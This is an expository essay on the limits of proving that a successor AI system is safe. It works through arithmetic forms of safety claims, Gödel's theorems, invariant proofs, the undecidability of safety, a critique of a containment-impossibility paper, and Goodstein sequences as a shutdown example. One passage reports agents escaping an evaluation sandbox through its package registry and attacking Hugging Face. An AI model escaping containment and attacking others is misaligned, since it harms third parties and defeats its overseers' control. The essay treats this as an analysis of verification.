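# Limits on proving universal safety claims about successor AI systems, with and without self-reference

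## What it takes to certify a universal claim about a successor

An AI system that writes software can also build or modify AI systems, including its own next version. In discussions of self-improvement, the existing system is called the *predecessor*, and the system it builds, becomes or hands over to is the *successor*. A predecessor that has to approve its successor needs evidence about what the successor will do. For some kinds of behaviour, the natural requirement is that the successor must never do a certain thing, on any input, at any time. Only a mathematical proof could fully meet that requirement, and logicians have known since the 1930s that proof has limits. Every consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can write out leaves some questions about numbers unsettled, and "does this program ever do X?" can be restated as a question about numbers.

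*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes approval as a gate. The current agent is a program p, the proposed replacement is a program q, and a procedure V(p, q) returns 1 or 0. The replacement goes ahead only if V returns 1. In present practice the gate is a test suite, a reward model (a model that scores outputs) or an automated reviewer. The gate has to stop and give an answer, but the behaviour it judges has no time limit. Moser and colleagues want the gate to recognise genuine improvements, but the limits of proof already affect the much narrower task of certifying that the successor never breaks one fixed rule.

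For that target, the predecessor could use proofs as its gate. It fixes a theory in advance, asks for a proof in that theory that the successor never breaks the rule, and runs a checking program on whatever it receives. A proof that a program can check is a *certificate*. The check always ends, so the gate always returns a verdict. The search for a certificate, however, may never end, a point Pérez-Acle (2026) stresses in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, which analyses a gatekeeper that judges programs from their code.

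### Safety as a statement about numbers

Let P be the successor program, and fix a specification, meaning an exact description of the events that count as violations. Write Viol(P, x, s) for "P, on input x, has produced a violation within s steps". This relation is decidable: a program can settle any case of it by running P on x for s steps and looking. The step bound matters, because without it the program might wait for ever for a violation that never comes. With the relation in hand, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, define the safety of P as

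$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x\, \forall s\, \neg\mathsf{Viol}(P, x, s),$$

that is, for every input and every number of steps, there is no violation. Programs and inputs are finite strings, and numbers can code finite strings, so Safe(P) is a statement of arithmetic even though its subject is software. Nor does it lose generality by speaking of finite inputs. A successor may exchange messages with the world for years, but at the moment of any violation it has received only finitely many of them, and x can code them all.

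"Safety" has a narrow technical sense here, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced, together with its counterpart "liveness", in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property rules out some bad event, while a liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually. Lamport argued that the two types are essentially different and that proving a program correct requires proving properties of both.

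The difference is in the logical form. Logicians classify arithmetical statements by the unbounded quantifiers ("for every number", "for some number") that precede a finite check. Three of these forms matter for software. In the table, an exploit is an input that leads P into a violation.

| Form | Example | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1: some n passes a finite check | P has an exploit | Yes | No |
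| Π1: every n passes a finite check | P has no exploit | No | Yes |
| Π2: for every n there is an m such that the pair passes a finite check | P eventually answers every request | No | No |

Safe(P) has two quantifiers, over x and over s, but both are universal and one number can code the pair, so it is Π1. Its negation is the Σ1 statement that an exploit exists. One run can prove the negation, because anyone given an input x₀ and a step count s₀ with Viol(P, x₀, s₀) can repeat the run and check it. Computer scientists call such a pair a *witness*. The Π2 example is harder to settle than either of the others. An answer to one request is no evidence that the next will be answered, and a request still pending after a million steps may be answered on the next step. No finite record can prove or refute the claim, which is why Pérez-Acle finds a duty to respond harder to certify than a prohibition.

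A passed test establishes with certainty one instance of the Π1 claim, ¬Viol(P, x₁, s₁), for a single input x₁ and number of steps s₁. A program can pass ten thousand tests and still violate the specification on another input, or on a tested input one step later. Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

As an example where the untested cases matter seriously, Pérez-Acle describes a short program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every feasible test, but nobody can certify that it is safe.

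An obvious objection is that real computers are finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle one could examine every reachable state. Kang and Kim accept this and count such an examination as a proof, since the list of cases is then known to be complete. But n runs to billions in an actual machine, and no computer could examine 2ⁿ states. In practice some states always remain untested, and only an argument that does not check states one by one can cover them.

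Kang and Kim's example of a clean record that failed is the incident of July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated evaluation environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out through its package registry by chaining vulnerabilities that no test had covered. The tests had validated a model of the environment in which the registry was only a channel for fetching packages. Kang and Kim concede that a proof about that model of the environment would have been valid without preventing the escape. Safe(P) concerns a program and a specification as written, and whether they match the deployed system is an empirical question.

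### Theories, proofs and Gödel's theorems

A *theory* is a set of axioms in a formal language, together with rules of inference. A *proof* in the theory is a finite sequence of formulas in which each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule; the last formula is the theorem. A theory is *recursively axiomatised* if a program can list its axioms. A program can then list the theorems too, by building proofs systematically and printing the last line of each. Without this condition there could be no certificates, because no program could check that a line in a proof is an axiom.

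The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and a scheme of induction, which supplies for every formula φ the axiom

$$\varphi(0) \wedge \forall n\,(\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n+1)) \rightarrow \forall n\,\varphi(n).$$

Under the induction scheme, if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. The scheme yields infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily recognise each of them. Logicians also use a much weaker theory, Robinson arithmetic or Q, which has seven axioms and no induction. Q cannot even prove the associative law of addition (Cheng 2020, *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*), but it can verify the outcome of any particular finite calculation, which will matter below.

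A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction. It is *sound* if every theorem it proves about numbers is true. (Moser and colleagues use "sound" differently, for a gate that approves only genuine improvements.) Soundness implies consistency, because a contradiction is false, but a consistent theory can have false theorems. A sentence is *independent* of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Independence is relative to a theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, any sentence that one system fails to prove is provable in another, such as one that adds the sentence as an axiom. Kurt Gödel's theorems therefore do not identify truths that are unprovable in every system.

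Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that every consistent, recursively axiomatised theory containing Q has an independent sentence. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent, recursively axiomatised theory T containing PA proves Con(T), the Π1 statement that no proof in T ends in a contradiction. (Somewhat less arithmetic than PA suffices for the second theorem.) The sentence Gödel constructed for the first theorem is also Π1, the same form as Safe(P), and for every sound theory of this kind some true safety claims have no certificate, though a great many do.

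### How a finite proof covers every run

Safe(P) concerns infinitely many runs, and a finite proof usually covers them all by using an *invariant*. This is a property of a program's states that meets three conditions, listed by Kang and Kim: it holds in every initial state, every step of the program preserves it, and it rules out a violation. Each condition concerns a single state or a single step, so a prover can establish it from the program's code without following any run. Ed Ashcroft introduced the idea in 1975 for programs with several parts running at once, and Lamport used it to extend an earlier method of Robert Floyd's.

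A toy controller keeps one counter, c, which starts at 0. At each step it reads a command. On "up" it adds 2 to the counter; on "down" it subtracts 2, unless the counter is 0; on anything else it leaves the counter unchanged. An odd value is a violation. A tester might run the controller on a thousand command sequences for a thousand steps each and see a million even values, but infinitely many runs would remain untested. The proof that no run produces a violation uses the invariant "c is even", that is, c = 2k for some whole number k.

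1. At the start c = 0 = 2 · 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose that c = 2k before some step. After the step the counter is 2k + 2 = 2(k + 1), or 2k − 2 = 2(k − 1) (which can happen only if k is at least 1), or still 2k. In each case it is even.
3. An even number is never odd, so a state with the invariant is not a violation.

Fix any input x and let φ(s) be the formula "on input x, the counter is even after s steps". Line 1 gives φ(0), and line 2 gives φ(s) → φ(s + 1) for every s. The induction axiom for φ then yields φ(s) for every s, so by line 3 no violation ever occurs on input x. Since x was arbitrary, this proves Safe(P), and the whole proof can be carried out in PA. The proof refers to no particular run, and its length does not depend on how long the controller operates.

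The invariant was easy to find in this case because it was simply the absence of a violation. If the specification counted only the value 7 as a violation, the controller would still be safe, but "c is not 7" would fail the second condition, because a counter at 5 has that property and "up" takes it to 7. The controller never reaches 5, but the proof has to show that. The solution is to prove a stronger property, that c is always even, which implies that c is never 7. Much of the work of verifying software is finding such stronger properties. Developers have nevertheless verified large programs; Kang and Kim cite an operating-system kernel and a compiler.

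### Why consistency is enough

A certificate shows that a theory T proves Safe(P), but the predecessor must establish that Safe(P) is true. This follows if T is sound, but soundness is a strong assumption because it requires every theorem of T about numbers to be true, whatever its logical complexity. For Π1 claims, it is enough to assume that T is consistent and contains Q. Suppose that such a theory T proves Safe(P) although Safe(P) is false.

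1. Because Safe(P) is false, there are particular numbers x₀ and s₀ such that Viol(P, x₀, s₀) is true: P on input x₀ really does produce a violation within s₀ steps.
2. The run that exhibits the violation is a finite calculation, and Q can verify the outcome of any finite calculation. So T, which contains Q, proves Viol(P, x₀, s₀), and from this single instance it proves that Safe(P) is false.
3. T now proves both Safe(P) and its negation, so T is inconsistent, contrary to assumption.

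Hence Safe(P) is true. Kang and Kim give this argument for safety claims. Its decisive second step is a standard fact of logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true. The argument relies on the same asymmetry that makes tests useful to an attacker. A false safety claim has a finite counterexample, and a theory with basic arithmetic can verify any given counterexample.

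Consistency does not guarantee that the claims a theory proves are true when they have the other two forms, Σ1 and Π2. If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom that PA proves a contradiction, which is the negation of Con(PA). Otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), against the second incompleteness theorem. But the enlarged theory is not sound. For example, it proves that a server answers every request if, on each request, the server searches through the proofs of PA and replies when it finds a contradiction. In fact, this server never replies. Yet every safety claim the enlarged theory proves is true, by the three steps above. For Σ1 and Π2 claims, a predecessor would need the stronger assumption that its theory is Σ1-sound, meaning that it proves no false Σ1 statement.

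Much therefore depends on the consistency of T, which T does not prove, by Gödel's second theorem. A stronger theory may prove Con(T), but its own consistency is then an assumption, and the same problem recurs for every stronger theory. Kang and Kim still think the trade is worthwhile. Without certificates, every new program adds another unproved Π1 statement, whereas Con(T) is a single statement shared by all proofs in T, and logicians have studied it for a century. A predecessor that reasons in T also does not need Con(T) to approve something like the toy controller, because the certificate already gives it Safe(P) as a theorem. The Löbian obstacle begins with successors that themselves act on proofs, because the predecessor then has to vouch for theorems it has not yet seen.

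## Why every sound theory misses some true safety claims

For every sound, recursively axiomatised theory T, there is a safe program that T does not prove safe. This limit applies even to successors that never act on a proof. A program can list everything that T proves safe, but no program can list exactly the safe programs, so the two sets differ. Because T is sound, every program it proves safe is safe, so the difference must be a safe program that T misses.

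### From halting to safety

Number all programs, and let "machine e" mean program number e started without any input. It either halts or runs for ever.

No program can list exactly the machines that never halt, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program L printed the numbers of exactly those programs that run forever when given their own number as input. Then one could write a program H that takes a number x, runs L, and halts if L prints x. Given its own number h, H halts exactly when L prints h, and L prints h exactly when H does not halt on h. This is a contradiction, so L cannot exist. Proofs that apply a procedure to its own number are called *diagonal arguments*. The result carries over to machines without input, because one can build the number x into program x. The machines that do halt are easy to list. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen 2012) gives the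 method: in round N, run the first N programs for N steps each and print the numbers of those that have stopped.

Each machine e converts into a program whose safety depends on whether e halts. Take some program B that violates the specification. Let P_e be the program that first simulates machine e and then, if the simulation ends, behaves like B. If e halts, P_e goes on to commit B's violation. If e never halts, P_e simulates for ever and never reaches B. Hence

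$$\mathsf{Safe}(P_e)\ \text{is true} \iff \text{machine } e \text{ never halts}.$$

Kang and Kim use this conversion under two conditions. First, at least one program must be able to violate the specification, since otherwise every program is safe. Second, the simulation must be neutral, meaning that it neither counts as a violation nor prevents B's violation afterwards. "Never send data to an outside address" meets both conditions. A prohibition that lapses after a million steps fails the second, because a violation that follows a longer simulation no longer counts. One could in principle check every case for that prohibition, since a program can read only a limited amount of input in a million steps.

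A program can also go through the theorems of T and print e for each one of the form Safe(P_e). Let C be the set of numbers it prints, and let N be the set of numbers e for which machine e never halts. If T is sound, each of its theorems Safe(P_e) is true, so every number in C is also in N. But a program lists C, and no program lists N, so some e is in N but not in C. For this e, the program P_e is safe, but T does not prove that it is. Since T is sound, it does not prove that P_e is unsafe either, so Safe(P_e) is independent of T.

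The argument requires that a program can list the axioms, because the theory whose axioms are all the true statements of arithmetic is sound and proves every true safety claim. That theory is useless as a basis for certificates, since no program can tell whether a given sentence is one of its axioms.

### Where soundness matters

The argument uses soundness twice, but a weaker assumption is enough in both places. If T is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, then every machine in C belongs to N, because such a theory proves no false Π1 statement. So every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic also fails to certify some safe program.

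Consistency alone does not guarantee that T leaves the claim undecided, because a consistent theory may refute a true safety claim. For example, suppose we add to PA the false axiom that PA proves a contradiction. A program that searches the proofs of PA and commits a violation only if it finds a contradiction is safe, but the enlarged theory proves that it is unsafe. T must be Σ1-sound to exclude such cases, since "P_e is unsafe" is a Σ1 statement. (Rosser's theorem requires only consistency, but it needs a more sophisticated construction than P_e.) A predecessor that unknowingly worked in the enlarged theory might reject a safe program because it had a proof that the program was unsafe.

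To conclude that P_e is safe when T cannot prove it, we have to assume something about T that T itself does not prove. Poonen illustrates this with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of their work. If ZFC proves only true theorems about integers, there is a particular polynomial equation such that ZFC proves neither that it has an integer solution nor that it has none. The equation must then have no solution, because ZFC could verify any solution by substituting the numbers. But this argument shows only that there is no solution *if* ZFC is consistent and proves only true theorems about integers. ZFC cannot prove that condition unless it is inconsistent, so the argument does not give a proof in ZFC that the equation has no solution.

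### Why more axioms do not close the gap

Suppose the predecessor learns that T misses Safe(P_e) for some particular safe P_e and adds the claim to T as an axiom. The new theory is still sound, and a program can still list its axioms, so the argument applies again and yields another safe program that the new theory does not certify. The same holds after any finite number of such additions. T misses infinitely many of the safe programs P_e, because if it missed only finitely many, adding a fixed table of them to the program that lists C would produce a program that lists N, which is impossible.

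Adding infinitely many true axioms at once does not help either, provided that a program can list them. If an automated process kept generating true axioms forever, all the axioms it ever added would still form one recursively axiomatised theory, and that theory would also miss some true safety claims.

According to Poonen, one can in principle compute an example of such a gap from the program that lists the axioms. The example depends on the axioms, so a different theory generally gives a different example. The argument does not identify any class of programs that no sound theory can prove safe.

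### Undecidable problems and independent statements

Writers on AI safety often run three claims together, and only two of them are theorems.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No algorithm sorts all programs correctly into safe and unsafe. | Proved |
| Every sound, recursively axiomatised theory fails to certify some safe program. | Proved |
| Nobody can certify the particular successor that now awaits approval. | Does not follow from the other two |

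Converting e into P_e also proves the claim about sorting. If an algorithm could sort all programs, we could run it on P_e to find out whether machine e halts. No algorithm can determine this for every e, so no algorithm can sort all programs.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised the point to properties of the function that a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it returns for each input. He proved that if some programs compute functions with a given property and others do not, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Returning an answer on every input is such a property, but having fewer than a hundred lines is not, because that depends on the program's text. Kang and Kim point out that the theorem does not cover safety in their sense either, because an escape happens during a run, and two programs may return the same outputs although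 only one of them opened a forbidden connection on the way. They therefore prove that safety is undecidable directly from the undecidability of halting, by the method that textbooks use to prove Rice's theorem.

Mathematicians use the word "undecidable" in two senses. A *problem* is undecidable if no algorithm answers all of its instances correctly. A single *statement* is sometimes called undecidable when it is independent of some set of axioms. Poonen observes that a single yes-or-no question can never be undecidable in the first sense. Either an algorithm that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

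The same is true of any finite number of questions. An appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a work on quantum physics, explains that ν instances have 2^ν possible tables of answers, one of which is entirely correct. A predecessor with a shortlist of twelve successors therefore faces a decidable problem, because one of the 4,096 possible tables is correct for all twelve. This doesn't help in practice, because the predecessor does not know which table that is. But it does mean that a particular successor's safety is not "undecidable" in Turing's sense, so undecidability is no reason to conclude that nobody can settle it.

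The two notions are connected, but in one direction only. If a problem is undecidable, then any theory whose theorems a program can list, and which answers no instance wrongly, leaves infinitely many instances open. Otherwise a program could answer every instance by searching for a proof or a refutation, with a table for the finitely many exceptions. The converse fails, and *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example from physics. A quantum system on a square grid, with an interaction between each pair of neighbouring sites, is *frustration-free* if a single state minimises the energy of all these interactions at once. The question is whether a given interaction has this property on grids of every size. This resembles a safety claim because one can check any particular size, and one bad size refutes the claim.

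Shiraishi proves that for each fixed number d of basic states per site, there is a grid size L(d) such that any interaction that is frustration-free on a grid of that size is frustration-free on every grid. The problem is therefore decidable for each d. Yet if ZFC is consistent, there is an interaction that is frustration-free on every grid although ZFC cannot prove it. The two results are compatible because no algorithm computes L(d) from d. For the value of d in the unprovable example, ZFC proves that a large enough size exists, but there is no specific number that ZFC can prove is large enough. Similarly, a predecessor could have a correct test for its successors but be unable to prove that the test is correct.

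### The order of the quantifiers

In the statement of the theorem, the theory comes first and the program second:

$$\forall T\ \exists P\ \big(\mathsf{Safe}(P)\ \text{is true and}\ T \nvdash \mathsf{Safe}(P)\big),$$

where T ranges over sound, recursively axiomatised theories and ⊬ means "does not prove". If we exchange the quantifiers, we get the claim that some safe program has no certificate in any such theory:

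$$\exists P\ \forall T\ \big(\mathsf{Safe}(P)\ \text{is true and}\ T \nvdash \mathsf{Safe}(P)\big).$$

Every safe program P can be proved safe in some sound theory. Adding Safe(P) to PA as an axiom gives a theory that is sound, because the new axiom is true, and that proves Safe(P) in one line.

A one-line certificate like this gives the predecessor no reason to trust P, because the predecessor could write the same line for an unsafe program. The enlarged theory would then be inconsistent, but to discover this someone would have to find a run with a violation, which is the original problem. Anyone who adds an axiom to prove P safe therefore still needs a reason to believe the axiom. Kang and Kim require the theory to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement, since otherwise every statement would count as assured.

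A mathematician can have good reason to accept a new axiom. It might follow from a general principle she already finds convincing, such as the consistency of the theory she has been using. The theorem allows this, but it rules out a final list of axioms, or a program for generating them, that is sound and certifies every safe program.

### "Superintelligence cannot be contained"

The best-known application of these ideas to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether program R, run on input D, will harm humans, and a controller that blocks R(D) if it will. It then describes a program HaltHarm that takes a machine and an input, runs the machine on the input, and then carries out a procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for Harm would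 solve the halting problem. This correctly proves that no algorithm can sort every pair of program and input into harmful and harmless. The conversion from halting to harm is essentially the one from e to P_e.

The title of the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues is about a kind of system that someone might build, which goes much further than their theorem about procedures for all cases. To get from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, they assume that its program can simulate every Turing machine, that its input can include whatever those machines take as input, and that its language contains an explicit operation for harming humans. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", by which they mean that no single algorithm solves every instance. They also say that the halting theorem leaves some programs predictable.

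The added assumption does not close that gap. An interpreter that simulates any machine it receives satisfies the part about simulation, yet it can be proved harmless from its code if no instruction connects the simulation to the harmful operation. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this when they say that running a Turing machine harms nobody, because the machine is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm as a single program is easily shown to be unsafe, since it causes harm when given any machine that halts. The undecidable problem is sorting its inputs into harmful and harmless ones, but a predecessor trying to prove a universal claim needs to know only whether any harmful input exists.

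Alfonseca and colleagues also hold that a solution would have to simulate R(D) to predict its consequences, but proofs by invariant need no simulation. They further argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. This fairly describes how hard the engineering would be, but the power of a language does not by itself make every program in it hard to certify. The toy controller with the even counter can be written in a general-purpose language, and it has a short proof despite its unlimited input.

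In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge compares the argument to a claim that nobody could prove Pythagoras' theorem because no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. It adds that engineers could build an AI system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. I think this last point needs some qualification, though the main objection is right.

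An AI system that writes and runs code executes programs that no designer chose. Nobody could predict every program it might write, so its certificate would have to be about the barrier that contains those programs.

The word "unverifiable" also has another meaning in this literature. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) mentions Rice's and Gödel's theorems as obstacles but concentrates on an infinite regress, in which a proof is only as trustworthy as its checker, the checker must itself be checked, and so on. The same worry applies to the certificate for the toy controller. It is a reason to doubt checkers in general, but it does not identify any safe program that lacks a proof.

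### Whether safety survives self-modification

Rice's theorem also has a consequence for systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns the number x of the current program into the number Φ(x) of the next one, and suppose that a program can compute Φ(x) for every x. Let K be a property that some computable functions have, but that the function with no outputs at all lacks. Suppose further that:

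- programs that compute the same function have successors that compute the same function;
- a program that never returns an output has a successor without K;
- at least one program with K has a successor without K.

Then no algorithm decides, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) agree about K, meaning that both have it or both lack it. By the first condition, whether they agree depends only on the function that x computes. By the other two conditions, agreement holds for at least one such function and fails for at least one other, so Rice's theorem implies that it is undecidable.

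Even when the theorem's conditions hold, an algorithm can sometimes tell whether the next program will have K if the current one is known to have it. For example, let K be "returns an output on every input", and let Φ cut every program down so that it answers only the input 0. This example meets all the conditions, but the successor of a program with K always lacks K. The undecidability here comes entirely from not knowing whether the current program has K.

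For some other rules, the stronger reading is correct. Suppose the successor of x simulates x on input 0 and, if x returns a number e, behaves like P_e. A program that merely returns e is plainly safe, but its successor is safe exactly when machine e never halts. Under this rule, therefore, no algorithm can predict for every safe predecessor whether its successor will be safe.

Even so, this result does not settle whether a given successor, or a given line of successors, can be proved safe. Suppose that version n of the toy controller adds 2n to its counter on "up", and on "down" subtracts 2n if the counter is at least that large. Each version replaces itself with the next, and no two behave alike. The invariant "the counter is even" holds in every version, and one proof in PA covers them all. A system can therefore keep changing its behaviour forever and still have a proof that it will never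 break a particular rule.

### When the predecessor chooses its successor

The theorem describes the worst case, and a predecessor has some control over which cases it faces. It can design successors with a proof in mind and discard any that turn out to be hard to analyse. CSER remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The programs P_e fit that description, since no engineer has a reason to make a violation depend on whether an unrelated computation ends. This is a successful objection to the claim that AI systems are bound to be uncertifiable.

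Suppose a gate is a program that never approves an unsafe successor. Running it on every program in turn produces a list of the ones it approves. No program can list all the safe programs, so the gate refuses some of them, and by the argument about finite tables it refuses infinitely many. This holds whether the gate relies on proofs, a trained model or a mixture of methods. Alfonseca and colleagues say that deciding whether a machine is harmful has, at best, a small but positive error rate. If the gate may refuse any program it cannot settle, all of its errors can be refusals of safe programs.

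The theorem does not establish how much is lost through those refusals. It does not imply that the refused programs include the most capable ones, or any that a predecessor would otherwise choose. A safe program without a certificate may also do the same job as a certified one, such as a copy of the uncertified program inside a monitor that stops it before any violation.

In practice a gate will refuse more successors than logic requires, because it cannot search for proofs indefinitely. Kang and Kim prove that any system that proposes and checks candidate proofs, and stops after a number of attempts it computes in advance, will fail to prove infinitely many provable statements. A better model finds more proofs within the same budget, but a failed search is inconclusive with any model. A predecessor that finds no certificate therefore cannot in general tell whether the successor is unsafe,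 whether it is safe but unprovable in T, or whether a slightly longer search would have found a proof.

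## Concrete statements that known theories cannot prove

The argument from the halting problem shows that every sound theory fails to prove some true safety claims, but it gives little idea of what those claims look like. Logicians have found true statements about ordinary objects, such as sums of powers, colourings and graphs, that particular theories cannot prove. The easiest of these statements to compute with concerns sequences that the mathematician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. PA cannot prove the statement, although a short argument with infinite ordinals shows that it is true.

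### Goodstein sequences

A number is in *hereditary base 2* when it is written as a sum of powers of 2, the exponents are written the same way, and so on until no number larger than 2 remains. Fernández-Duque and Weiermann (2020), in *A walk with Goodstein*, give the example 22 = 2^(2^2) + 2^2 + 2. The Goodstein sequence from n starts with n in hereditary base 2. Replacing every 2 by 3 and subtracting 1 gives the second term. Writing the second term in hereditary base 3, replacing every 3 by 4 and subtracting 1 gives the third. The base goes up by one at every step, and the sequence stops if it reaches 0.

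The sequence for 3 starts with 3 = 2 + 1. Replacing the 2 with 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. In base 3 this number is the base itself, so it becomes 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. In base 4 the number 3 is a single digit, so changing the base no longer affects it and each step just subtracts 1. The whole sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, 139, and it does eventually reach 0. From the second term on, the base rises by one at each step and the last digit falls by one until it reaches 0. If the last digit reaches 0 at base b, the next subtraction has to borrow, so the last digit becomes b in base b + 1 and takes b more steps to reach 0 again, at base 2b + 1. So b + 1 doubles each time the last digit returns to 0. The last digit is first 0 at base 5 (the term 60), so b + 1 takes the values 6, 12, 24 and so on. Counting the doublings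 until every digit is 0 gives a sequence of 3 · 2^402,653,211 − 2 terms, a number with more than 121 million digits.

### Why every sequence ends

Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence from every n reaches 0. The proof uses *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first one after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The proof relies on the fact that a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. For example, a descent from ω must first go to some finite number k, and then it has at most k steps left, although k can be arbitrarily large.

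Each term of a Goodstein sequence gets an ordinal if we replace the current base by ω. The sequence from 4 then looks like this:

| Base | Term | Term written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base from 3 to 4 makes the number larger but does not change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base in both cases. Subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. So the ordinals decrease at every step, even while the terms grow. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the sequence must reach 0.

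### Why PA cannot prove it

Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can code the ordinals below ε₀ as numbers, and for each particular one it can prove that every computable descent from it ends. It cannot prove this for all of them at once, because Gerhard Gentzen had shown in 1936 that such a proof would yield the consistency of PA. Goodstein's theorem needs the result for all of them, since the starting numbers 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 correspond to the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

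This explains why the obvious proof fails in PA, but some other proof might still succeed. To rule that out, one can compare how fast functions grow. PA proves a function *total* if it proves that some program for the function returns an output on every input. The yardstick is a family of functions called the Hardy hierarchy, with one function for each ordinal up to ε₀:

$$H_0(n) = n, \qquad H_{\alpha+1}(n) = H_\alpha(n+1), \qquad H_\lambda(n) = H_{\lambda[n]}(n).$$

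The third rule is for ordinals λ, such as ω, that have no immediate predecessor. Here λ[n] is the nth member of a fixed increasing sequence with limit λ; for example, ω[n] = n and ω²[n] = ω·n. So H_ω(n) = 2n and H_{ω²}(n) = n·2ⁿ, and the later functions grow much faster. Stan Wainer proved that for every function that PA proves total, some H_α with α below ε₀ eventually exceeds it.

If the first term of a Goodstein sequence has the ordinal α, the sequence reaches 0 at base H_α(3) − 1. For the sequence from 3, α is ω + 1 and H_{ω+1}(3) = H_ω(4) = 8, so the base is 7, which agrees with the calculation above. As the starting number increases, α eventually exceeds each ordinal below ε₀, so the lengths of the sequences eventually outgrow every function that PA proves total. If PA proved that every sequence ends, it would prove that the length is a total function, so PA does not prove that every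 sequence ends. *Some Reflections on the Relationship Between Logical Incompleteness and Concrete Incompleteness* (Cheng, 2024) presents this as a general method for Π2 statements. If the least m that works for n grows about as fast as H_{ε₀}, PA cannot prove that such an m exists for every n.

### A successor that has to shut down

Suppose a successor takes a number n, computes the Goodstein sequence starting from n, and must shut down when the sequence reaches 0. Its predecessor needs a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the successor always shuts down. PA can prove this for any single n, because the run is finite and PA can verify finite runs. When the run is too long to write out, as it is for n = 4, PA can instead use induction up to an ordinal that depends on n. But PA cannot prove that the successor shuts down for every n, even though this is true.

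The claim that PA cannot prove here is Π2, since it says that for every n there is a step at which the successor stops. It is not a safety claim in the sense of Safe(P), because a successor that is still running has not yet broken any rule. The two kinds of claim are far apart in this example, since at a billion terms a second the run from 4 would outlast the present age of the universe by a factor with more than 121 million digits. A predecessor that cares about shutdown would surely want a deadline, and "on every input n, the successor stops within f(n) steps" is a Π1 claim if a program can compute f. For any f that PA proves total, this successor misses the deadline on some input, so the claim is false and the predecessor can in principle refute it with a finite run.

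No amount of knowledge about safety would yield a proof of shutdown, as the following argument shows. Let π be a true Π1 statement, "every m passes the check D", and suppose that PA with π as an extra axiom proved that every Goodstein sequence ends.

1. PA alone would then prove that for every n there is an m such that either the sequence from n reaches 0 within m steps, or m fails the check D.
2. So PA would prove total the function g that returns the least such m.
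3. Because π is true, no m ever fails the check. So g(n) is simply the number of steps that the sequence from n takes to reach 0.
4. But that number grows faster than any function PA proves total, which is a contradiction.

Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and finitely many Π1 axioms can be combined into one. So even a predecessor that had every true safety claim as an axiom, including Con(PA), could not prove that this successor always shuts down.

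### Colourings and the soundness of PA

Paris and Leo Harrington had published another example in 1977. It modifies Ramsey's theorem, which implies, for example, that any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. More generally, for any numbers e, c and k there is an N such that, however one colours the e-element subsets of {1, …, N} with c colours, some set H of at least k numbers has all its e-element subsets in one colour. PA proves this theorem. The *Paris–Harrington principle* adds the condition that H must have at least as many members as its smallest member. The set {3, 8, 20} meets this condition, but {5, 8, 20} does not, because it has fewer than five members. The principle is true, since it follows from a version of Ramsey's theorem for infinite sets, but PA does not prove it.

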